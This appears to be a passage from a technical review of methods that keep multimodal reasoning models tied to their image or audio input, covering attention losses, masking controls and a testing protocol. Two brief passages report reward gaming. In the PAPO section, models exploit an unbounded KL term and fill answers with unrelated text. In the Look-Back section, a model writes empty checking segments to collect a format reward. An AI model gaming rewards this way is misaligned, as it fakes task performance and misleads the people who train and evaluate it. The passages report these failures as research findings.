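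*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. One version inverted the human relevance scores, so the model learned to be sensitive to regions people had considered irrelevant. Other versions used random scores, either fixed at the start or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

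| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. HINT models trained on relevant and on wrong regions were both right or both wrong on 90 to 92 percent of test questions, compared with 84 percent for relevant-region HINT and the baseline.

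Nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where HINT with relevant regions raised accuracy from 41.1 to 65.2 percent. Accuracy on counting and other number questions rose only from 12.0 to 13.8 percent, although these depend heavily on attending to the right part of the image. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra losses acted as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. Here that weakened the model's tendency to answer "no". HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0 to 73.9 percent. On VQAv2, where the training and validation sets have matching answer distributions, it also lowered validation accuracy, from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

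To test this explanation, they replaced the visual supervision with a loss that contains no visual information:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, 0)$$

Here $p$ is the model's score for each possible answer, $y$ marks the correct ones, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. The second term pushes the scores of all answers toward zero, including the correct ones. Applying this term to 1 percent of the training data gave 48.9 percent accuracy, as good as HINT and SCR.

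Supervising the relevant regions improved the sensitivity maps somewhat. When the version of HINT trained on relevant regions answered correctly, the region its answer was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant ones 30 percent of the time, more often than in the versions trained on wrong regions. Accuracy also improved, but the better maps explained little or none of that gain.

Later work disputed how far this result generalises. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) argued in *VisFIS* that supervision can help if it does more than match human maps. They also trained the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to be maximally uncertain without them, and to keep its answer when irrelevant regions change. Their method improved accuracy whether or not the training and test answer distributions matched. The three added objectives train the model's outputs under changed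 inputs, so they target its reliance on the input much more directly than an attention loss does.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, questioned the test sets instead. They measured whether each answer relied on the relevant parts of the image. GQA-CP-large, another dataset with shifted answer distributions, is designed to penalise guessing, but about two thirds of the correct answers from both models they tested on it did not rely on those parts. They conclude that on such tests, accuracy and grounding can each improve without the other.

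### Evidence from the reasoning text

Besides accuracy, *Faithful-MR1* checks whether the written reasoning uses the visual facts stated in the response. The test covers 788 responses to MathVerse questions in which all the information about the figure is in the image. Gemini 3 Flash lists the visual facts needed for each problem, then judges each response. "Perception Coverage" is the share of these facts that are stated correctly in the response. "Faithful Use" is the share of those correctly stated facts that the solution then relies on, without changing or contradicting them later.

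| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Perception Coverage | Faithful Use | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.2 | 63.3 | 26.5 |
| VPPO | 65.1 | 62.9 | 41.9 |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 45.1 |

VPPO is an RL method that gives more weight to tokens that depend on the image. The table has no row for outcome-only GRPO, so it can't show how much of the 3.4-point rise in Faithful Use over the untrained model comes from supervising attention rather than ordinary RL.

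The rise in Faithful Use also looks less impressive alongside the fall in Perception Coverage. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of necessary facts that a response both states and uses, which is about 41 percent in all three rows. The trained model therefore used about the same share of the facts but stated fewer that it left unused, which fits with its shorter responses. VPPO also improved accuracy by 15 points with no rise in Faithful Use, so changes in Faithful Use don't explain most of the accuracy gain.

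A more basic limit is that Faithful Use relies on a language model's judgement of the text, which measures whether the text is accurate and coherent but gives little evidence of whether the answer would change with the image. A solution can state that an angle is 55 degrees and use that value consistently, even if the model being tested guessed it from the wording of the question. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also drew the boxes for training, so its scores and the training data may reflect the same assumptions about which facts matter.

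### Evidence from before training

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the signal VAttnPO uses, the match between each token's attention and a reference map, is related to the model's answers. Before training Qwen3-VL-8B, they ran diagnostics on it using 1,429 responses to 200 questions.

For the token intervention, they took the 20 percent of image patches with the most attention in the reference map. They ranked each reasoning token by how much of its image attention went to those patches, then hid the top 15 percent of tokens from everything the model processed afterwards. Hiding them lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer more than hiding the same number of low-ranked tokens, random tokens or tokens at similar positions. The differences were large, at 0.85 to 1.01 standard deviations.

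So the words a model writes while attending to the relevant region matter more to its answer. But those words are probably often numbers and object names, which would matter wherever the model was attending. Hiding "55 degrees" should affect the answer more than hiding "therefore". The comparison matched tokens by position but not by type, so it can't show whether attention or the type of word explains the difference.

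The other diagnostic, an index permutation, tested whether the location of attention matters. Attention was further from the reference map in wrong responses than in right ones. This gap almost disappeared when Zheng and colleagues shuffled the map's weights across patches. The connection with correct answers therefore depends on where the model attends, not just on how concentrated its attention is.

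These are good reasons to train on this signal, but both diagnostics use the model from before that training, so they can't show its effects.

### Training with the target in the wrong place

Shrestha and colleagues' control applies directly to attention losses. If training a model to attend to misplaced evidence works as well as training it to attend to the real evidence, something other than attention to the real evidence caused the gain.

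EASE passes this test. Correct boxes raised its average score by 2.2 points over training with no attention loss, while random boxes lowered it by 3.4. The drop was largest on V*, the visual search benchmark, where random boxes lowered the score from 87.4 to 81.9. The untrained model scores 80.1 there, so random boxes removed most of the gain from outcome-only RL.

The contrast with the 2020 result makes sense, because VQA-CPv2 reverses the training distribution, so almost anything that weakens what a model learned in training raises its score. As far as anyone has shown, the benchmarks for EASE have no such reversal, and a loss that only interferes with training lowers the score on them.

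The right measure of the benefit is still the 2.2-point gain over training without an attention loss, because the 5.6-point gap between correct and random boxes also includes the harm from random boxes. The random-box control rules out generic regularisation, but it doesn't show that answers depend more on the evidence. Correct boxes could, for example, help the model learn better visual features that it then uses in the same way as before.

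VAttnPO passes a similar test, since shuffling its reference map during training lowered its score to slightly below GRPO's. Self-Saliency, which rewards the model for attending to objects as the text mentions them, also passes. It gained nothing over ordinary RL when it used a fixed box in the centre of the image.

MAPO needs an equivalent control but has none. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy because a model that has learned to use the image should be able to improve on new questions without getting much worse on its training questions. MAPO's attention loss did lower training accuracy slightly, and Xiao and colleagues describe the loss as a regulariser. It may well work by making the model use the multimodal input. But an equally strong penalty on low attention to something irrelevant, such as the system prompt, might also regularise the model. Training a version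 with that penalty would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Masking the evidence

Changing the input tests reliance more directly, but only if the questions depend on what was changed. In an early attempt, *Interpretable Visual Question Answering via Reasoning Supervision* (2023) used an attention-similarity loss to train a model on questions about film scenes, then hid the people and objects mentioned in each question. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points for the model trained with the loss and by 1.9 points for the one trained without it. Both models kept more than 95 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the questions evidently didn't require seeing what was hidden, and the 0.9-point difference is little evidence that the loss increased reliance on the image.

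Hu and colleagues ran a much stronger version of this test on 1,000 held-out examples. They masked either the annotated evidence or a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. They also tested the models on the question alone.

| Accuracy (%) | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Other region masked | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Evidence masked | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Question only | 12.8 | 12.5 |

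Masking the evidence instead of a matched region lowered EASE's score by 65.2 points and DAPO's by 53.8. Masking an irrelevant region lowered the two models' scores by about the same amount (6.2 and 5.6 points), so attention training apparently didn't make the model more sensitive to masking in general.

EASE's higher accuracy in the control condition explains some of the 11.4-point difference between the two models' gaps. EASE led DAPO by 2.7 points with the matched irrelevant region masked and trailed by 8.7 with the evidence masked, so its lead in the control condition accounts for less than a quarter of the difference. EASE still lost more in proportional terms. Masking the evidence instead of the irrelevant region cut the number of correct answers by 86 percent for EASE and 73 percent for DAPO.

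With the evidence masked, DAPO still scored 6.8 points higher than it did with the question alone, so it was getting some useful information from the rest of the image, while EASE got none. Perhaps DAPO could sometimes infer a hidden object from its surroundings, whereas EASE had learned to rely on the object itself. EASE is designed to encourage that reliance, but it could be a disadvantage when an object is partly covered and its surroundings are a useful clue.

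This comparison of DAPO and EASE is the best available evidence that an attention loss changed what a model bases its answers on, because the loss is the intended difference between the two. The result applies most directly to images where the evidence for the answer fits in a few boxes.

### Blocking attention to the evidence

Masking an image shows that the model needs the evidence, but not that it gets the evidence through the attention that EASE trained. To test this, Hu and colleagues left the image intact and changed how response tokens attended to it at the supervised layer. They took the attention off the evidence tokens and spread it over the other image tokens. In the control, they removed the same amount of attention from image tokens outside the evidence.

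| Accuracy (%) | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Attention to other regions reduced | 77.6 | 80.5 |
| Attention to evidence removed | 74.8 | 74.4 |

Here accuracy was 6.1 points lower than in the control for EASE and 2.8 points lower for DAPO. These drops are 7.6 and 3.6 percent of control accuracy, so EASE's higher starting accuracy again explains little of the difference. However, EASE puts more attention on the evidence, so the intervention removed more attention from it. The larger drop suggests that this additional attention carried information the model used, though each unit of attention may not have become more useful.

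EASE led DAPO by 3.3 points with normal attention and by 2.9 in the control, but the lead disappeared when attention to the evidence was removed at this one layer (last row). Most of EASE's advantage therefore seems to depend on the attention that the loss trained. This conclusion is less certain than the masking result. Removing that attention lowered EASE's accuracy by 3.3 points more than DAPO's, or 33 questions out of 1,000, and Hu and colleagues report no confidence interval for that difference. Because EASE's training targeted this layer, EASE may also have come to depend on it for work that DAPO does in other layers.

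Both models still answered about 74 percent of the questions correctly. Masking the evidence lowered EASE's accuracy more than ten times as much as blocking attention to it at the supervised layer, so most of the information about the evidence must have reached the answer in other ways. Response tokens can attend to the evidence in every other layer. They can also get it indirectly from neighbouring image tokens or from the question's tokens, whose attention the intervention didn't block. Blocking attention in several layers at once would show how much these routes overlap. These results support Hu and colleagues' decision not to treat the supervised layer as a full account of how the model uses visual information.

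### Silencing and replacing the recording

Xiao and colleagues tested MAPO and GRPO after silencing each recording, replacing it with another of the same length, or removing it. Of the four groups of 200 questions they used, two were random samples from MMAU and MMSU, and two contained only questions that the original Qwen3-Omni model got wrong without the audio. The table shows how many more points MAPO lost than GRPO under each change, next to its lead over GRPO with the original audio.

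| Questions | MAPO's lead, original audio | Extra loss, silence | Extra loss, other recording | Extra loss, no audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, random | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| MMAU, audio needed | 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| MMSU, random | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| MMSU, audio needed | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

MAPO lost more accuracy in all 12 comparisons. Much of the extra loss reflects its higher starting accuracy, as shown by comparing the extra loss in each row with MAPO's initial lead. On the random MMSU questions, for example, MAPO started 8 points ahead and lost 9.5 points more without the audio, so it ended only 1.5 points behind. The clearest effect beyond this was on the MMAU questions that need audio, where MAPO went from 7 points ahead to 8 points behind.

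Without the right recording, MAPO scored no higher than GRPO in 11 of the 12 comparisons. If MAPO had only become better at guessing from the question, it should have stayed ahead, so its accuracy gain depends on the audio.

These comparisons don't show how much the attention loss contributed, because MAPO also gives more weight to tokens affected by the audio, and that alone could make the model rely more on the audio. With 200 questions per group and no reported confidence intervals, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

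Another experiment did compare MAPO with and without its attention loss. Xiao and colleagues masked either the parts of each recording that the model attended to most or random parts of the same total length. With 50 percent of the recording masked, removing the most attended parts lowered the score by 6.8 points more than random masking when the model was trained with the attention loss, and by 4.6 points more when it was trained without it. With 5 percent masked, these gaps were 1.8 and 0.3 points. But the two versions barely differed with 10 percent masked, and with 30 percent the gap was slightly larger without the loss. The most attended parts seem to matter in both versions, but the results only weakly suggest that the attention loss made them matter more.

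### Changing the input late in the reasoning

These interventions all change the input from the start of the response. A model could pass them all by reading the image or recording more carefully at first, writing down what it found and never going back to the input. Testing for attention decay requires changing the input after the model has written part of its reasoning.

Xiao and colleagues ran this experiment on 200 questions from the MMAR benchmark that require audio. They let the model reason with the full recording, kept the first quarter, third or half of its response, and had it continue from that text with or without the recording. They recomputed the model's internal state for the retained text in each condition, so when the recording was removed, the model had only that text as a source of information about the audio.

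| Share of response kept | Accuracy lost by removing audio | Same final answer, audio kept | Same final answer, audio removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 17.0 points | 92.0% | 62.5% |
| One third | 14.0 points | 93.0% | 73.5% |
| One half | 6.0 points | 95.5% | 86.0% |

The recording became less important as the text grew, but it still mattered halfway through. All three losses in accuracy were statistically significant. By the halfway point, the model's own description of the sound was a good but incomplete substitute for the recording.

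The experiment closest to MAPO's purpose tested only the original thinking model, so it shows the problem before training but not whether MAPO training fixes it. Repeating it on models trained with GRPO, MAPO without the attention loss, and full MAPO would take 3,600 continuations, which would need little compute compared with training.

If MAPO teaches a model to describe the recording more fully at the start, the model will need the recording less later, so removing it will hurt performance less. This would look like a failure even though the model had improved. Having every model continue from the same text avoids this problem. Replacing the input, as VisualSwap does with images, is better still, because the existing text is then wrong and the model can correct it only by using the new input.

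### A protocol for new methods

A team that wants to know whether its attention loss or reward changed the model's decisions could run five tests:

1. Train a baseline on the same data with the same rewards and number of steps, but no attention term. Use several random seeds for each version, and report accuracy on the training questions too. If the attention term improves new questions only while making training questions worse, suspect regularisation.
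2. Train a control with the target in the wrong place. For a loss on total attention, use an irrelevant block of text as the target. The real target should beat the baseline, and the misplaced one should not.
3. Mask the evidence at test time, and separately mask a region of the same size elsewhere. The gap between the two should be larger with the attention term than in the baseline. If accuracy with the evidence masked also rises, some of the improvement doesn't depend on the evidence.
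4. Stop responses at several points, replace the input with one that changes the right answer, and have both models continue from the same text. The model with the attention term should switch to the new answer more often, especially at the late points. As a control, use a replacement that differs only in an irrelevant detail, after which the answer should stay the same.
5. Test both models on problems where looking shouldn't matter, such as geometry questions that state every length and angle in the text. Their scores should be about equal. A gain would suggest that part of the improvement elsewhere has nothing to do with the image, and a drop would show that the extra attention interferes with reasoning.

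A pass on the fourth test is the strongest evidence that a method counters attention decay, since it requires the model to use its input after it has already committed itself in writing. The published results for the four methods in this section cover only some of the protocol:

| Method | Beats same-data baseline | Misplaced target | Changed input, trained model | Late change, trained model | Symbolic control |
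|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | Yes | Passed | Passed, with matched masking | Not reported | Not reported |
| VAttnPO | Yes | Passed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| MAPO | Yes | Not reported | Passed, but attention loss not isolated | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Faithful-MR1* | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

EASE has the strongest record, but a late-change test on it would be most useful after training it with longer responses.

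## Other ways to keep long reasoning tied to the input

Training can also encourage a model to rely on its input without supervising its attention weights. Some methods test what the model predicts or perceives and train it on the result. Others put the image back into the context partway through the reasoning, or teach the model to return to the image on its own.

### Training the difference that the image makes

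Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted 200 errors from a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67 percent of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, responds by adding input reliance to the training objective. It runs each rollout through the model a second time with a random 60 percent of the image patches blacked out, then adds this term, which training maximises:

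$$\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $o$ the response, $q$ the question and $I$ the image. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.01 or 0.02. PAPO trains the model to increase the divergence, while *Faithful-MR1* uses a similar one to decide which tokens to reward. PAPO needs no boxes and no stronger model.

Suppose the model gives the number "55" a probability of 0.9 with the real image and 0.3 with the masked one. This token contributes the log of their ratio, 1.10, to the divergence. Raising the real-image probability to 0.99 increases the contribution only to 1.19. Lowering the masked-image probability to 0.03 instead increases it to 3.40, although the model reads the real image no better than before. The masked-image probability can always fall further, so the contribution has no upper limit.

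The estimator printed in the paper strengthens this incentive. It computes $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the first probability divided by the second, so the same drop from 0.3 to 0.03 raises the value from 0.90 to 25.6. The standard estimator for this divergence uses the inverse ratio and would rise from 0.43 to 2.43. It helps to check which estimator the code uses before setting $\gamma$.

### Collapse and the entropy fix

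In practice, the model exploits the term. With $\gamma$ at 0.02 and no extra safeguard, the 7-billion-parameter model began filling its solutions with unrelated text. At 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed too, with an average score of 34.4, compared with 47.9 for GRPO. Larger models and fully black images made collapse more likely or faster. The warning signs were a falling training reward, more updates hitting GRPO's clipping limit, and rising entropy with and without the mask.

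Wang and colleagues fixed this by penalising both entropies. They estimate entropy from the log-probabilities of the response's own tokens, so penalising the masked entropy pushes those probabilities back up, which counters the exploit. Penalising both entropies gave an average score of 61.7. Penalising only the normal entropy also prevented the collapse but scored 61.1, while penalising only the masked entropy just delayed it. A stronger KL penalty toward the reference model also worked, but scored 60.4.

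One run whose entropy penalty was too weak collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.4, slightly above GRPO's 58.8. It scored 92.5 on a counting benchmark, compared with GRPO's 73.9, and this gain offset losses on most of the other benchmarks. A benchmark average is therefore not enough to detect this kind of collapse.

PAPO's advantage also depends heavily on the baseline, as the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show:

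| Baseline | Baseline score | PAPO on the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| DAPO, which collapsed | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 |

The PAPO paper's headline gain of 17.5 percent is a relative improvement over the DAPO run that collapsed. PAPO gained 0.2 and 0.9 points over the two stronger baselines. The 3-billion-parameter model gained more, from 50.2 to 53.2 without the reference penalty.

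PAPO didn't make models worse at ignoring useless images in the one test of this, even though it applies its term to every token, including late steps that need only the preceding text. When Wang and colleagues attached images of random noise to text-only questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.6 with PAPO and 50.8 with GRPO.

The second pass made each training step 42 percent longer for the 7-billion-parameter model (367 seconds, up from 259) and 19 percent longer for the smaller one. Inference takes the same compute as before, apart from any change in response length.

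### Training only on image-dependent tokens

VPPO uses the same comparison more cautiously. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, found that only a small share of tokens depend strongly on the image, mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical words. VPPO blacks out each image patch with probability one half, measures how much each token's prediction changes, and updates the model only on the 40 percent of tokens whose predictions change most.

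VPPO also multiplies each rollout's advantage by a factor that starts at 0.9 and rises with the rollout's average dependence on the image. Like VGPO's multiplier, this discourages a wrong answer more strongly if the answer depended on the image. VPPO sets the factor by comparing rollouts across the whole batch, so it partly favours questions that need the image over others.

VPPO passes no gradient through the masked prediction, so training puts little pressure on the model to make that prediction worse. VPPO should also need less compute than PAPO because the masked pass needs no backward step.

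Huang and colleagues averaged eight benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 55.0 |
| Update a random 40% of tokens | 54.8 |
| Update the most uncertain tokens (best of four settings) | 56.0 |
| Update the 40% most dependent on the image | 57.1 |
| Reweight rollouts only | 56.3 |
| VPPO (both) | 57.5 |

Learning from fewer tokens, chosen at random, did not help by itself, so the gain comes from which tokens the model learns from. The DAPO baseline had the same entropy penalty as VPPO, which makes this comparison fairer than PAPO's main one. The gain was smaller at 32 billion parameters, where the average rose from 63.5 to 64.6.

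VPPO is less suited to attention decay. If the model has stopped using the image by the later steps, the tokens in those steps score low on visual dependence and get no update. VPPO can strengthen steps that already use the image, but it has no direct way to make the model use the image again once it has stopped.

### Quizzing the model as it reasons

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explicitly targets late reasoning with a method called VAPO. Before training, GPT-5 is given each image without the question and writes short claims about it, half of them true and half false, such as "Point C is at the bottom-right of the triangle." During training, VAPO cuts each response at 20 random points, appends a claim at each one and checks whether the model being trained judges it correctly.

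If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgement at position $a_k$ in a response of length $T$, the perception reward is

$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

so a claim at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. VAPO multiplies this reward by 0.1 and adds it only if the final answer is correct. Without that gate, a model could score well by hardly reasoning at all, since it judges claims best before it has written much. But the gate doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying small differences when every answer in a group is correct, so one lucky guess on a claim could still change the advantages a lot.

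VAPO measures whether the model can use the image when asked about it, which VisualSwap showed can be very different from using it unprompted. A response can also earn VAPO's reward by describing the whole image, because the model can then judge later claims from that description.

Accuracy rose as Tian and colleagues increased the number of checks from 0, which is plain GRPO, to 20. In their main tables, VAPO averages 51.1 on six mathematical benchmarks and 63.1 on four general ones, compared with 49.1 and 59.9 for Vision-R1, the best open model compared. Those leads can't be attributed to the perception reward alone, because other groups trained the competing models on different data.

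### Supplying the image again

A simpler approach is to put the image back into the context during the response. Tian and colleagues tried this without any training, inserting a smaller copy of the image at four points. This raised two existing reasoning models' averages on four benchmarks by about 1.5 and 1.3 points. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" raised them by about 0.6. But the image was in a new user message, while the sentence was in the model's own response. A user's turn made a large difference in VisualSwap, so some of the image's advantage may come from the change of turn.

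Sun and colleagues, whose image-removal test appeared earlier, designed Take-along Visual Conditioning to train the model for this. They collected about 200,000 long solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model and inserted the image again midway through each, with a prompt such as "Let me see the image again." They trained Qwen2-VL on these solutions, and the program supplies the image again the same way when the model answers new questions. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on three mathematical benchmarks.

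| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the solutions alone | 38.3 |
| Image re-supplied only when answering | 41.0 |
| Image re-supplied only in training | 41.4 |
| Both | 43.2 |

Re-supplying the image adds 4.9 points over fine-tuning on the same solutions. This may help explain why deleting the image halfway lowered the score by only 2.2 points in the removal test. The model may have been making poor use of the image, even though the image could still have helped. This is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models.

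The second copy can be small. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of image tokens into one token left accuracy almost unchanged (43.2, compared with 43.1 for the full copy). In the earlier example, where the model weights all tokens equally, a 1,000-token image receives 19 percent of the attention after 4,000 written tokens. A full second copy would raise this to 32 percent, but a compressed one would raise it only to about 20 percent. So the benefit probably comes mostly from placing the image where the model is ready to reread it, and much less from increasing the image's share of the context.

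Chu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen Look Again*, let the model choose the moment. Reinforcement learning first teaches it to write reflections, with a reward for keeping them close to 100 tokens on average. Fine-tuning then teaches it to use image tokens that the program copies into the context whenever a reflection begins. They report the time per answer on MMMU:

| Version | Accuracy | Seconds |
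|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.6 | 8.7 |
| Reflection in text only | 58.8 | 17.5 |
| With the 25% most attended image tokens | 55.6 | 17.9 |
| With the 50% most attended image tokens | 59.1 | 18.3 |
| With all image tokens | 60.3 | 22.3 |

Reflecting in text alone doubled the time with almost no gain. Copying the whole image added another 4.8 seconds and 1.5 points. On a separate set of photographs, it also lowered the share of described objects that weren't in the picture from 8.7 to 3.7 percent.

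Copying only a quarter of the tokens made the model worse than the untrained one, whereas Take-along Visual Conditioning lost nothing by keeping a sixteenth of its tokens. This is probably because Take-along Visual Conditioning averages tokens, which keeps a coarse version of the whole picture, while copying only the most attended tokens leaves out whatever the model has not already looked at.

### Teaching the model to look back unaided

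*Look-Back* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) teaches Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a marked segment in which it checks its reasoning against the original image, without supplying any of the input again. Prompting alone raised the model's average on five mathematical benchmarks from 48.3 to 50.3, but the model wrote the segment in only 62 percent of its responses.

To make the model do this more reliably, they had OpenAI's o4-mini insert checking segments into about 10,000 of the model's own solutions, then fine-tuned the model on them. They then ran GRPO with a slightly larger format reward for responses that contain a checking segment. GRPO alone averaged 65.7 over eight benchmarks. Adding the format reward without the fine-tuning gave 66.7, and the full method gave 67.6 when the check came during the reasoning and 67.3 when it came after a first solution.

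Attention to the image was 4.2 percent inside these segments and 3.0 percent in the ordinary reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that corrupting the visual analysis inside a segment turned many correct answers into wrong ones. This shows that the answer depends on the segment's text, but the model could have written that text without using the image. Replacing the image just before the segment begins would better test whether the text depends on the image.

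The format reward is also easy to game. An older model, Qwen2-VL, learned to write empty segments and collect the reward without checking anything.

### How the results and costs compare

The table below shows how much each method improved on a reasonably close baseline and what it required. The gains come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The table omits VAPO because its main comparisons are with models trained on different data.

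| Method | Gain in points | Baseline | Extra training requirement | Extra inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 2.9 | DAPO | Boxes, attention at one layer | None |
| MAPO (audio) | 2.3 | GRPO | 11% more time | None |
| PAPO | 0.2 to 2.9 | GRPO, without and with reference penalty | 42% more time per step | None |
| VPPO | 2.5 | DAPO | One forward pass per rollout | None |
| Take-along Visual Conditioning | 4.9 | Same solutions, image shown once | Image inserted into solutions | A compressed image |
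| Qwen-LookAgain | 1.5 | Text-only reflection | Two training stages | 27% more time |
| Look-Back | 1.9 | GRPO | 10,000 edited solutions | A checking segment |

A few results compare attention supervision with output-based training more directly. On matched data, *Faithful-MR1* averages 51.3 on seven benchmarks and VPPO averages 49.5. *Faithful-MR1* also learns from boxes and worked solutions that VPPO doesn't have, so its 1.8-point lead isn't due only to supervising attention. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, EASE scored 66.0, VGPO 65.2, VPPO 64.4 and PAPO 64.0, again from separate training runs. These results suggest only that attention supervision is competitive with output-based training, and perhaps slightly better when good boxes are available.

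### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what a team has available:

1. If it can't retrain the model but can afford slower answers, it should supply the image again in a new user message. A compressed copy is a sensible first attempt.
2. If it has boxes and can store attention weights, a box-targeted loss on correct rollouts has the best evidence. Memory can be the obstacle, because efficient attention software avoids storing these weights. For a 2,000-token response in a 3,000-token context, one layer with 28 heads produces 168 million weights, or about 340 megabytes at two bytes each.
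3. If it has no boxes but can afford an extra forward pass, VPPO is a better starting point than PAPO. It has a larger gain over a stable baseline and no unbounded term to control.
4. If the errors occur late in long responses, EASE, VPPO and PAPO don't specifically address them. Re-supplying the image does, and so does VAPO if the team can pay for the claims.

The choice also depends on what the team needs to show. PAPO's signal measures reliance on the image more directly than attention does, but neither is independent evidence once the model has been trained on it. A model that has learned to predict differently when patches are blacked out will do badly on masked images, whether or not it uses intact ones any better. Testing PAPO therefore requires swapping in an intact image that changes the correct answer. Masking the evidence is still an informative test for an attention loss, because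 the model never trained on masked images.

Methods that reinsert the image during reasoning are especially easy to test by reinserting the wrong image. If the model relies on the reinserted image, its answer should change to match it. Reinserting a blank image of the same size would also show how much of the gain comes from the interruption and the extra text.
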